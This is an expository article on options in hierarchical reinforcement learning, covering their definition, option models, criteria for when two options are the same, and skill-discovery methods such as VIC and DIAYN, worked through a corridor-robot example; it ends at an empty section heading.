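# What makes one option different from another in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and how outer actions relate to the decisions behind them

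## What is an option?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. The agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. In the basic theory, it makes a new choice at every time step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning also lets it choose in larger units. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller going from San Francisco to New York, who first picks an airline and then a way of getting to the airport, with motor commands at a lower level. An option is one of the larger units, a course of action, possibly many steps long, that an agent can choose as a whole.

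Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the definition that researchers still use. *OneDemo*, on learning from a single demonstration, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, both from late 2026, restate it with little changed except the notation. In decision theory, "options" are the alternatives that an agent weighs, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

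### States, actions and rewards

Options are defined on top of a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state and picks a primitive action, the smallest choice in the model. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action. The modeller decides what counts as a primitive action. It could be applying a torque to a joint or moving to the next square.

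A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each primitive action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\cdots$$

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected sum from a given state onwards is the value of that state under the policy.

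In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a battery charger in cell 3 and a door in cell 6. The state is the cell the robot is in. It has two primitive actions, left and right, and each always moves it one cell. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the first three steps contribute −1, −0.9 and −0.81 to the return.

### The three parts of an option

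Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I holds the states in which the option may start.
- The option policy π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

The agent selects an option in a state that belongs to I, then draws a primitive action from π. The environment moves to a new state, where the option stops with probability β. If it does not stop, the agent draws another action from the same π, and the process repeats until the option stops. Since β applies only on arrival in a new state, every option lasts at least one step.

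Sutton and colleagues give the example of an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its termination condition is that the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door in them. Another of their examples is an option for docking a mobile robot with its charger. A designer might write its policy only for states in which the charger is in sight, and have the option stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The initiation set and termination condition limit where the option runs, so the designer doesn't have to specify what the robot should do in other states.

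The corridor has two options of this kind. Option C goes right until it reaches the charger in cell 3, and may start in cells 0 to 2. Option D goes right until it reaches the door in cell 6, and may start in cells 0 to 5. Wherever both can run, they have the same policy, which chooses "right" with probability 1. They differ in where they may start and where they stop. For C, β is 0 in cells 0 to 2 and 1 in cell 3, while for D, it is 0 in cells 0 to 5 and 1 in cell 6.

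*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) drops the initiation set and treats an option as just a policy and a termination condition, so any option can start anywhere. In the corridor, the designer would then have to specify what C does in cell 5, where going right never brings the robot to the charger. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that many papers assume options can start anywhere, and that others stop every option after a fixed number of steps.

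An option that ends after a fixed number of steps, such as ten, needs a small extension of the theory, because the β defined above depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues call options that depend only on the current state Markov options. They also allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier.

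A primitive action can also be an option. The option for "right" can start wherever the action is available, its policy chooses "right" with probability 1, and β is 1 in every state. It moves the robot one cell and stops. If we convert every primitive action this way, the agent always chooses among options, some of which last a single step.

The term "option" covers both primitive actions and longer courses of action. In earlier work the three authors had used "macro-actions", "behaviors", "abstract actions" and "subcontrollers" for similar structures, and they wanted a word free of those associations. They concede that "option" does not suggest anything longer than a primitive action, but say this is intentional because they wish to treat short and long courses of action alike, "and thus we prefer one name for both".

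### Choosing options and running them

Something has to select the options. The high-level policy, written μ, gives the probability of picking each option o in each state s, and it spreads that probability only over options that may start there:

$$\sum_{o:\,s\in I_o}\mu(o\mid s)=1$$

In cell 4, for instance, μ can pick D or one of the two one-step options. It cannot pick C.

The usual way of combining the two levels is call-and-return. The agent picks an option, runs it until it stops by itself, and only then consults μ again. If option o is running when the agent arrives in state s′, the chance that option o′ governs the next step is

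$$\Pr(o'\mid o,s')=\bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,\mathbf 1[o'=o]+\beta_o(s')\,\mu(o'\mid s')$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 if o′ is the option already running and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the case in which o carries on, the second the case in which it stops and μ chooses afresh. (μ may choose the same option again, if it can start there.) A computer program that calls a subroutine and waits for it to return works in much the same way. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, the scheme spreads the cost of one high-level choice over many steps, and the price is commitment: a robot that has picked D cannot turn back at cell 4, whatever it finds there, unless the designer adds a rule for interrupting options.

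Whatever happens on the higher level, the robot still performs one primitive action per step. The rule over primitive actions that results from running μ and its options is the flat policy, flat(μ). If h is the history so far and s the present state, then

$$\mathrm{flat}(\mu)(a\mid h)=\sum_o \Pr(o\text{ is running}\mid h)\;\pi_o(a\mid s)$$

The history in this formula matters because the flat policy may depend on more than the current state, even when μ and all the options depend only on that state. Suppose μ picks D in cell 0, C in cell 1, and the one-step option "left" in cell 3. A robot that sets out from cell 0 rolls through cell 3 on its way to the door. A robot that sets out from cell 1 stops at cell 3 and turns back. The two robots follow the same rules but leave cell 3 in opposite directions because different options brought them there. Sutton and colleagues give the example of two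 options, one for picking up an object and one for putting it down, that may call for different actions in the same intermediate state.

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the difficulty by counting the running option as part of the agent's memory. The probability of each next action may depend on the running option as well as the cell, but it is fixed once both are given.

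### What an option leads to

To plan with an option, the agent has to know what will come of it. The option model supplies that in two parts. For an option o started in state s at time t and ending k steps later, the reward part is

$$r^{o}_{s}=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}\right]$$

and the part that predicts the end state is

$$p^{o}_{ss'}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr(o\text{ ends in }s'\text{ after }k\text{ steps})$$

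The second quantity, the end weight, mixes how likely the option is to end in s′ with how long it takes to get there. In the corridor nothing is left to chance, so each option has a single end state and the sums are short. From cell 0, C takes three steps. Its reward is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and its end weight at the charger is 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot is certain to reach the charger; the weight falls short of 1 purely because the arrival lies three steps off. D takes six steps from the same cell, with a reward of −4.686 and an end weight of 0.9⁶ = 0.531 at the door. Both models depend on the starting cell:

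| Start cell | C: reward | C: end weight at cell 3 | D: reward | D: end weight at cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.71 | 0.729 | −4.686 | 0.531 |
| 1 | −1.9 | 0.81 | −4.095 | 0.590 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | −3.439 | 0.656 |
| 3 | cannot start | – | −2.71 | 0.729 |
| 4 | cannot start | – | −1.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | cannot start | – | −1 | 0.9 |

The models of two options can be combined to predict the result of running one after the other. If the robot runs C from cell 0 and then D from cell 3, the total reward is −2.71 + 0.729 × (−2.71) = −4.686 and the final weight is 0.729 × 0.729 = 0.531. Running D alone from cell 0 gives the same values.

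With these two quantities the agent can compute the value of a state under a high-level policy without looking at single steps:

$$V^{\mu}(s)=\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid s)\Bigl[r^{o}_{s}+\sum_{s'}p^{o}_{ss'}V^{\mu}(s')\Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the value of choosing option o in state s. Suppose being at the charger has a value of 10 and being at the door has a value of 12. From cell 0, the value of C is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58, and the value of D is −4.686 + 0.531 × 12, or about 1.69. The robot should therefore go to the charger, even though being at the door has a higher value. Being at the door would need a value above about 17.4 to justify the longer trip.

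Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with any fixed set of options, each run until it stops, forms a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which choices take varying amounts of time. Existing methods for such problems therefore apply directly. These methods treat each option as an indivisible unit with a starting state, a reward, an end state and a duration. The theory of options also allows the agent to examine the policy inside an option.

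An experiment in the same paper shows how options can speed up planning in a grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. Each of the eight options leads from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. When the goal was in a hallway and the planner used only primitive actions, correct values spread outwards by one cell per round of computation, so most of the grid still had none after two rounds. With the exit options, two rounds covered every cell. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the exit options alone could never reach it, and the planner needed the primitive actions as well. Options cannot improve on the best result achievable with primitive actions, but they can make a good plan much quicker to find. A badly chosen set can slow the search down.

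### The other sense of the word

In decision theory an option is whatever the agent compares by expected utility. To keep the two senses apart, such an alternative is here a decision-theoretic option, and "option" alone keeps its meaning from reinforcement learning. The standard rule tells an agent to take the alternative A with the highest

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(O_i\mid A)\,U(O_i)$$

where the O's are the possible outcomes, U is how much the agent values each of them, and P is how probable the agent thinks each is, given A. (A rival school, causal decision theory, replaces the conditional probability with a slightly different quantity. The problem below arises either way.)

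The expected utility formula assigns a number to any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is enormous, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about. Hedden divides deciding what to do into two stages, identifying the decision-theoretic options and then ranking them, and observes that philosophers have worked on the second stage at length and largely neglected the first.

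Besides leaving out the past, a description of an option must not assume facts the agent does not know. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) describes a walker who finds a shrub with berries that may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose they are in fact blueberries, so that the walker can eat a blueberry by eating one. Let eating a blueberry be worth +1, poisoning −10 and walking on 0, and let the walker think the two kinds equally likely. "Eat a blueberry" scores +1, which beats walking on, but "eat a berry from this shrub" scores −4.5, which loses to it. Both phrases describe the same act, but only the second takes account of the walker's uncertainty. A description can also be too general, as "eat something" is, because it does not distinguish eating the berry from eating a cracker in the walker's bag.

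A high-level policy that picks the option with the highest expected discounted reward follows the expected-utility rule, with reward in place of utility, so the robot's options are also options in the decision-theoretic sense. The two senses differ in where the set of options comes from. In reinforcement learning, someone gives the learner either its options or a procedure for building them from data, which Klissarov and colleagues call option discovery. Even with option discovery, the primitive actions come with the model. The corridor robot can pick C, D or a one-step option in cell 0 because its designer specified those choices.

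A decision theorist who studies only abstract decision problems can stipulate the set of options in the same way. As Schwarz argues, a theorist who wants to explain or judge the choices of real agents cannot do this, because their decision problems do not come with the set already specified. The theorist must say what belongs in the set and under which description. For example, a real robot's wheels may jam, so it is not obvious that it can choose to "go to the charger" rather than only to "set off for the charger".

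This raises three questions. The first is when two options are the same option. In cell 2, C and the one-step option "right" produce the same move and stop in the same place, though they are different triples. The second is whether an outer action, something an observer could see such as the turning of wheels, can be a decision-theoretic option, or whether only the decision behind it can. A decision here is the inner event or state that settles what the agent does and causes the outer action. The third is why one stretch of behaviour can fit several decisions, or several intentions, the aims and plans with which an agent acts. For example, a robot rolling from cell 0 to cell 1 makes the same movement whether it is running C or D.

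## When are two options the same option?

In cell 2, option C and the one-step option "right" both move the robot to the charger and stop there, so a designer listing the robot's options could count them as one. But C can also start in cells 0 and 1, and "right" can also start beyond the charger, which is a reason to count them as two. Two options might count as the same if they have the same triple, the same identifier (the index, vector, goal or phrase a system uses to refer to an option), the same behaviour from every state where they may start, or the same option model.

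### Triples and identifiers

The strictest test comes from the definition of an option as ⟨I, π, β⟩. Two options are the same if they can start in the same states, follow the same policy and have the same termination condition. Sutton and colleagues apply this test to an imagined option that would have picked the same actions as the one that ran, but stopped one step later. "Formally this is a different option," they write, and formally the agent did not run it. In the corridor, let C4 be an option that starts where C does and goes right until cell 4. From cell 0, the robot makes the same first three moves under C and C4.

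They raise the case because the difference matters so little for learning. Every move is evidence about all the options that would have made it. In their method, intra-option Q-learning, the agent takes each step and then updates the estimated value Q of every option whose policy agrees with the action taken:

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,U(s',o)-Q(s,o)\bigr]$$

α sets the size of the correction, and U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ with o running, whether o then continues or stops. When the robot rolls from cell 0 to cell 1, that one step improves the estimates for C, C4, D and "right". Sutton and colleagues prove that, for Markov options with deterministic policies, the estimates converge to the correct values whichever options the agent runs, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. In their four-room grid, a learner that picked only random primitive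 actions learned the values of the exit options without ever selecting one.

Two options can also have different triples but always behave the same way. Let C0 be the same as C, except that it also stops if it arrives in cell 0. Both options only go right, so neither ever arrives in cell 0, and β applies only on arrival. No run of the robot could therefore show which of the two it has. The triple is still the right test for anyone who has to write, store or edit an option, because a part that has no effect now may have one after the next edit.

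Klissarov and colleagues distinguish an option from its identifier, which they define as an element z that "uniquely denotes an option", with an associated triple ⟨I_z, π_z, β_z⟩. Each identifier has one triple, but the definition allows two identifiers to share the same triple. Suppose a learner has four numbered slots and, after training, slots 1 and 2 both contain C, slot 3 contains D and slot 4 contains "right". Slots 1 and 2 affect the robot's movements only through the sum μ(1|s) + μ(2|s), so an engineer could merge them and add their probabilities without changing the flat policy.

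The duplicate can still affect learning. If the learner updates only the slot it chose, it splits its experience of C between two estimates. If it explores by picking slots at random, it runs C from cell 0 half the time instead of a third. Anyone who counts slots will also count four options when the robot has three.

An identifier can also stay the same while its triple changes. Each round of training that alters the policy in slot 1 produces a new triple, so by the strict test the slot may have held thousands of options. An engineer who says that "the option" has improved means the slot. Identifying options by slot is a sensible way to track which choice earned a reward and which parameters to adjust, but it is a poor way to count the different things the robot can do. The terminology adds to the confusion, since some recent work uses "skill", otherwise a loose synonym for "option", to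 mean the identifier alone, as Klissarov and colleagues note.

### Behaviour and option models

Perhaps two options are the same if they make the robot do the same things. More exactly, they must have the same initiation set, and from every state in it they must give the same probability to every sequence of states and primitive actions, including the point where the sequence ends. By this test, C is the same option as C0 but differs from C4 and from "right", although C and "right" behave the same way if the robot always starts from cell 2.

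Whether two options behave alike also depends on the environment. On a slippery floor, the robot might slide back from cell 1 to cell 0, where C0 would stop and C would continue. Comparing behaviour is therefore a good test for a finished robot that stays in its own building, but it is risky if the robot will be moved elsewhere.

The option model leaves out everything between the start and the end except the expected discounted reward. Two options can therefore behave very differently and still have the same model, although options that behave alike always share one. From cell 0, C always reaches the charger in three steps, with a reward of −2.71 and an end weight of 0.729. A faulty shortcut might reach the charger in one step with probability 0.81 and otherwise never stop, with a reward of −1 on every step. Its end weight is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, the same as C's. An endless run of −1s has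 a discounted sum of −10, so the shortcut's expected reward is also the same, at 0.81 × (−1) + 0.19 × (−10) = −2.71.

The two models are identical, although one robot in five never comes back from the shortcut. At this discount factor, an agent that cares only about expected discounted reward has no reason to prefer C. But the models differ if the discount factor is 0.95, where the end weights are 0.857 for C and 0.770 for the shortcut.

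The equation for the value of a state under a high-level policy supports this permissive test. It averages over the options that the policy may pick in that state, and each option is worth its expected reward plus the sum of its end states' values, each multiplied by its end weight. An option therefore affects the equation only through its probability of selection and its model. If two options can both start in s and have the same model there, shifting probability from one to the other does not change the equation for s, because both are worth the same in s whatever the values of the end states. The equations for the other states do not change either, and the whole system has only one solution, so every state keeps its value.

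The argument also covers planning for the best policy, where the value of the best option replaces the average. If two options have the same initiation set and the same model throughout it, a planner can delete either one without losing value, because duplicating a value doesn't change the maximum. If their models differ in some state, some assignment of values to the end states makes one option worth more than the other. Two such options are therefore worth the same for every assignment of end-state values if and only if their models are equal. All this assumes call-and-return, a fixed reward and discount, and a high-level policy that depends only on the current state.

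### One choice or two

The composite "C, then D" shows why the initiation set matters. Sutton and colleagues count running one option to its end and then another as a new option. Such a composite usually needs memory because it has to act differently once the first part ends. This one doesn't, because C and D both go right everywhere. It may start in cells 0 to 2, goes right, and stops at the door in cell 6. As a triple, it differs from D only in its initiation set, since D may also start in cells 3 to 5.

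From cell 0, the composite and D have the same behaviour and the same model. A planner can delete the composite and keep D. If it deleted D instead, a robot in cell 4 could reach the door only by choosing one step at a time.

Choosing the composite once still differs from choosing C and later choosing D, because a robot that chose C can choose something other than D when it reaches the charger. Suppose again that being at the charger is worth 10 and being at the door is worth 12. Taking D from the charger is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 12 = 6.04, so a value of 10 means that the robot has a better choice there than D. From cell 0, C is worth 4.58 and the composite only 1.69. The difference of 2.89 is the discounted value of being free to choose again at the charger.

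If the high-level policy always picks D at the charger, the freedom to choose there has no value, and both ways of getting to the door are worth 1.69. But one way still involves two choices rather than one, so a learner that updates its estimates each time an option ends would make an extra update before reaching the door.

### Two routes to one door

Now suppose the corridor forks at the charger into north and south passages, each three steps long, which meet again at the door. Option N takes the north passage and option S takes the south. They have different policies and pass through different cells, but from the charger each has a reward of −2.71 and an end weight of 0.729. With the door worth 12, each is worth 6.04, and one of them is redundant for call-and-return planning.

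Suppose someone adds a reward of 1 to the second step of the north passage. N's expected reward rises by 0.9 to −1.81 and its value to 6.94, while S's value stays at 6.04. Neither option's program has changed, but a planner that had deleted N as a duplicate would now lack the better route.

N and S can also differ in value without any change in the rewards along the way. Suppose a second exit, worth 11, lies one step off the first cell of the north passage. Under call-and-return, the exit doesn't affect the value of N, because N runs straight past it. But if the robot may abandon an option for something better, it will leave N after one step, because from there continuing to the door is worth 7.82 and taking the exit is worth 8.9. Starting N is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 7.01, compared with 6.04 for S. An agent that can switch midway needs to know which cells an option passes through, and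 the option model does not include them.

### Options that match across different states

All four tests compare options from the same starting states, but the corridor is symmetrical about the charger. C starts in cells 0 to 2 and goes right to the charger, and a mirror-image option could start in cells 4 to 6 and go left to it. The two options share no starting states and take opposite actions, so they fail the tests of triple, behaviour and model. But both go to the charger, and it seems wasteful to make a robot that has learned one learn the other from scratch.

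Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *Relativized Options*, deal with this by mapping the full problem onto a smaller one. The mapping, an MDP homomorphism, has two parts. A function f takes each state to a state of the smaller problem, and for each state s a function g_s translates the actions available there. The smaller problem must have matching probabilities and rewards:

$$P'\bigl(f(s),g_s(a),f(s')\bigr)=\sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=f(s')}P(s,a,s''),\qquad R'\bigl(f(s),g_s(a)\bigr)=R(s,a)$$

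In the corridor, f(s) can be the distance from the charger. The translation turns "right" into "closer" on one side of the charger and "farther" on the other. A relativized option has a single policy in the smaller problem ("go closer"), and the agent translates each action back into "left" or "right" depending on which side of the charger it is on.

The test environment has five similar rooms, each containing an object that the agent must collect. The agent uses the same option in every room, which is to get the object and leave, but its actions are translated to fit the room. For example, "east" in the option's policy becomes "west" in room 3 and "north" in room 5. The agent had to choose the right translation for each room from eight candidates, made up of reflections and quarter turns. It usually did so within a few updates, and it learned about as quickly as an agent that knew the translations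 from the start.

Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms*, from the same year, extends the idea to actions of varying length. It requires the probabilities to match separately for each possible duration, so it would distinguish C from the faulty shortcut. The paper also uses the idea to group options that need quite different movements. A robot arm may have one option for grasping a cylinder and another for grasping a block. If the smaller problem records only whether the arm holds the object firmly and whether the object is at its target, both options become "grasp".

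It is debatable whether a relativized option is a single option. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes relativized options as labels for a set of options. That description fits the definition of an identifier better than that of an option, since "get the object and leave" picks out one triple in the full problem only after someone specifies the room and the translation. This is the reverse of the duplicate slots, because one name covers several triples.

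Exact matches are rare outside designed examples, as Ravindran and Barto acknowledge. One remedy is to measure how much two states differ. Bisimulation counts two states as equivalent if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance, which is zero for equivalent states and grows as the two states' rewards and transitions diverge. Using options in place of actions extends the comparison to longer courses of action.

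*Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (Castro and Precup, 2010) uses such distances to decide which actions to carry over from a small task to a large one. Transfer worked better with options than with primitive actions alone. Castro and Precup also found the metric too pessimistic. The standard version bases the distance between two states on their worst-matching action, so it can place them far apart because of an action that no sensible agent would take in either. *Automatic Construction of Temporally Extended Actions for MDPs Using Bisimulation Metrics* (Castro and Precup, 2012) uses a bisimulation metric to build the options themselves.

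Another approach is to divide the states into blocks and tie each option to one block. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, define options that can start anywhere in a block and stop as soon as they leave it, so two options for the same block can differ only in their policies. If cells 0 to 2 form one block and cells 3 to 5 another, C qualifies but D does not, because D continues past the boundary. The robot therefore has to choose an option twice to reach the door from cell 0. But a deterministic high-level policy that picks one such option per block determines how the robot acts in every cell, regardless of its history. With unrestricted options, the next move can depend on which option is running, as in the earlier example of the two robots at cell 3.

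Abel and colleagues then ask how much an agent loses if each block contains an option that is only similar to the best one. If the agent follows the similar option to the edge of the block and acts optimally afterwards, its return may be at most ε lower than with the best option. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε in the corridor. The two options can leave the block at different places. Abel and colleagues also derive a bound for options with similar models. In this bound, an error in the expected reward is multiplied by up to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 in the corridor. An error in the end weights is multiplied by that factor, the number of states and the largest possible reward. Both bounds are for the worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

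In an experiment on a four-room grid, one good option per room was enough for a learner to find a near-optimal policy from little experience. With more options, a good policy was still available, but the learner ended up with a worse one after the same amount of experience. Near-duplicate options may therefore make learning harder even if they are harmless in a planner's equations.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, start from the abstract plan and ask which options can carry it out. An abstract action specifies a reward within a block and a discounted chance of moving to each neighbouring block. An option realises the action if, from every cell where the robot may enter the block, it falls short of these values by no more than set tolerances. Two quite different options can therefore realise the same abstract action, since an option may take any route inside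 the block and may exceed the specified values.

It is hard for one promise to hold at several entrances to a block. In an example from Cipollone and colleagues, the discounted chance of reaching the next block is about 0.57 from one entrance and 0.34 from another that is ten steps farther away. A promise of 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.09 holds at the nearer entrance but fails at the other. To narrow the range of entrances, they let an option's initiation set depend on the previous block as well as the current one. In the corridor, a robot that rolls back from the charger always enters the first block at cell 2, so one value is enough. Their framework includes every MDP homomorphism as a special case and also covers some abstractions that no homomorphism can capture.

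### Does sameness depend on the use?

Whether two options are the same seems to depend on what they are used for. One might object that this abandons the original question, because if C and its mirror image are one option for a trainer and two for a planner, there seems to be no fact about how many options the robot has.

Whether two options are the same has a definite answer once we specify what they are used for. Given the rewards, the discount factor and the rule for switching, we can prove whether N and S are interchangeable. They are interchangeable in the plain fork, but not when the north passage carries an extra reward. The answer depends on the task, not on anyone's preference about how to count options.

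Mathematically, two options are identical only if they have the same triple, so one could object that any others are merely similar. But the triple also records choices the modeller made for convenience. Suppose a designer adds the battery level to the state description and has every option ignore it. Every option's triple changes, but the robot in the corridor behaves exactly as before, so it would be odd to say that it had acquired new options.

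The objection is stronger against tolerances. Suppose three options end at the door with weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and differ in nothing else that matters. With a tolerance of 0.06, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. Sameness is transitive, so matching within a tolerance is not sameness. A tolerance therefore cannot sort options into kinds or determine how many there are, though it can justify replacing one option with another at a limited loss, as in the bounds that Abel and colleagues prove.

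The exact tests can also be ordered from strictest to loosest. Options with the same triple behave alike in every environment, and options that behave alike have the same model under every reward and discount. The reverse does not hold, so merging options is safe only while their use stays fixed. A designer who doesn't yet know where the rewards will be, or whether the robot will be able to switch midway, should keep both N and S.

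## How do learning systems tell one option from another?

Options must exist before their triples, behaviour or models can be compared. A system that builds its own options needs a criterion of difference while it is still learning, or all its options may turn out alike. The quantity that the system maximises determines this criterion. Some methods give each option its own goal, others reward options for producing recognisable outcomes, and others keep whatever options earn the most reward in the task.

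### A goal for each option

The simplest way to keep two options apart is to give them different goals. A designer or a program picks a state b as the goal and defines an option reward, which Klissarov and colleagues distinguish from the environment's reward because it exists only inside the agent:

$$r_b(s)=\mathbf 1[s=b],\qquad \beta_b(s)=\mathbf 1[s=b]$$

The option receives a reward of 1 when it reaches b and stops there. In the basic version it may start anywhere, and any reinforcement learning method can train its policy to maximise the discounted option reward.

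If the goal is the charger, the resulting option goes right in cells 0 to 2 and left in cells 4 to 6, so C and its mirror image become a single option. Where the corridor forks, N and S share the door as their goal, so the learner learns one option for reaching the door, which may take either passage.

It is harder to choose the goals. Much of the work in the 2000s looked for bottlenecks, states such as doorways that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of finding them. McGovern and Barto looked for states that lie on successful paths and not on failed ones. The Q-Cut algorithm finds the narrowest place at which to cut the map between a start and a goal. Şimşek and Barto used betweenness, which measures how often a state v lies on the shortest paths between other states:

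$$b(v)=\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}$$

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for the pair.

With equal weights, and counting each pair of cells once, the charger scores 9, because each of the three cells on its left pairs with each of the three on its right. Cells 2 and 4 score 8, and cells 1 and 5 score 5. The two end cells, one of which is the door, score 0 because no path between two other cells passes through them. The robot would therefore get an option for reaching the charger but never one for reaching the door. Q-Cut identifies no clear subgoal, because every link between cell 0 and the door is equally narrow.

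These methods need an explicit map of the states, so they struggle with large or continuous problems. Spectral methods assign each state a number e(s), taken from an eigenvector of a matrix that records which states are connected. They scale better because neural networks can approximate these numbers from experience. An option's reward for a step is the change in this number, e(s′) − e(s). In the corridor, the simplest version of the matrix has an eigenvector that rises steadily from one end to the other. An option that follows this rise goes to an end of the corridor, as D does, and the charger has no special role. So two ways of picking goals from the same map can produce different options.

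Goals can also come from other options. In skill chaining, another method in Klissarov and colleagues' survey, the agent first learns an option for the final goal and estimates where that option is likely to succeed if started. Reaching this region becomes the goal of the next option. If the robot can reliably reach the door only from cells 4 and 5, its next option will aim for cell 4. A robot with a better first option might aim for cell 2 instead, so how a robot divides a task into options depends partly on how well it could act at the time.

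### Options that end in different places

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) doesn't use goals chosen in advance. It counts two options as intrinsically different if one can infer from the final state which of them ran. Suppose one option always leads to state 1 and two others always lead to state 2. By this definition, the agent has two intrinsic options, no matter how often it picks each of the two that lead to state 2.

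To turn this into an objective, let Z be the option identifier, which the program draws with probability p(z), and let S be the state in which the option ends. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) maximises the mutual information between them:

$$I(Z;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The two forms are always equal. The first is large when the options end in many different places but each one ends somewhere predictable. The second is large when the identifier is hard to guess beforehand but easy to infer from the end state.

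Written out, the second form is the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z). The program knows p(z), but it does not know p(z|s), the probability that option z ran given that the run ended in s. It therefore trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to predict the identifier from the end state. Using the wrong probabilities can only lower the average logarithm, so

$$I(Z;S)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\bigr]$$

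The expression in brackets becomes the reward at the end of the run. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's predictions and adjusting the option policies to earn more of this reward.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 and runs C or D with equal probability. An untrained discriminator gives each option a probability of 1/2, so the reward is log₂ ½ − log₂ ½ = 0. Once it has learned that C ends at the charger and D at the door, it gives the correct option a probability of 1. The reward for every run is then log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit, which is the highest average possible with two equally likely options.

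Now suppose that D breaks down at the charger one time in four. Of the runs that end at the charger, 80% are runs of C and 20% are runs of D. The reward for C is then log₂ 0.8 + 1 = 0.68. The reward for D is 1 when it reaches the door and log₂ 0.2 + 1 = −1.32 when it breaks down. The average over all runs is 0.55 bits. Gregor and colleagues interpret the average reward as the logarithm of the number of different options the agent has. By that count, the robot has 2^0.55, or about 1.5, different options, although it has two triples.

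One test of the method used 30 options in a grid with a 20% chance of a random push after each step. Without any reward from the environment, the agent learned options that led to different small areas of the grid.

### Options that visit different states

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave the discriminator every state along the way instead of only the last one, which provides a reward at each step. Their method, known as DIAYN, has the objective

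$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)\;=\;H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

where S is now any visited state and A is the primitive action. The reward for each step is again log q(z|s) − log p(z). The last term on the right is a bonus for acting as randomly as possible while staying recognisable, which pushes the options away from one another.

DIAYN runs each option for a whole episode and learns no termination condition, so C and D, which both always go right, would be the same option. To make them different, the robot needs a third primitive action, waiting, so that C can go to the charger and wait there. C and D would then differ in their policies instead of in when they stop.

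Over six steps from cell 0, this version of C spends one step each in cells 1 and 2 and four at the charger, while D spends one step in each of cells 1 to 6. Cells 1 and 2 give no information about which option is running. At the charger, the probability that it is C is 80%, and in cells 4 to 6 it must be D. The average reward is 0.37 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for the end state. If the run lasts 20 steps and D waits at the door, the average rises to 0.76 because the shared cells make up less of the run.

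The options can therefore overlap for a while and still be worth learning. Eysenbach and colleagues show this with an agent that starts in a hallway leading to a large room. Its options all go through the hallway, where they are hard to tell apart, and then spread out in the room.

The discriminator is given states rather than actions because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, an outside observer can't see an action that has no effect on the environment. If a robot arm squeezes a cup that doesn't move, for example, an observer can't tell how hard it is squeezing. Giving the discriminator actions would also let options score well without reaching different states. Suppose the robot had two buttons that both moved it right. One option could use the first button and the other option the second, and they would get the full 1 bit while going to exactly the same places.

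Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a simple grid, the best solution divides the states evenly between the options, assuming that each option's visits match its long-run distribution over states. With two options, each gets half the grid and the mutual information is log 2, or 1 bit. The bonus for random actions also favours short borders between the halves, because an option has to act less randomly near a border to avoid crossing it. A doorway makes a short border, so DIAYN tends to separate options at the bottlenecks that earlier methods used as goals.

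The two methods can also differ in how they pick options during training. VIC can learn p(z), in which case it picks the most distinctive options more often. Eysenbach and colleagues found that on a simulated running robot this soon left only a handful of options in use, since the others received no more training. DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform, and on simulated robots it learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward.

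### Options that take different paths

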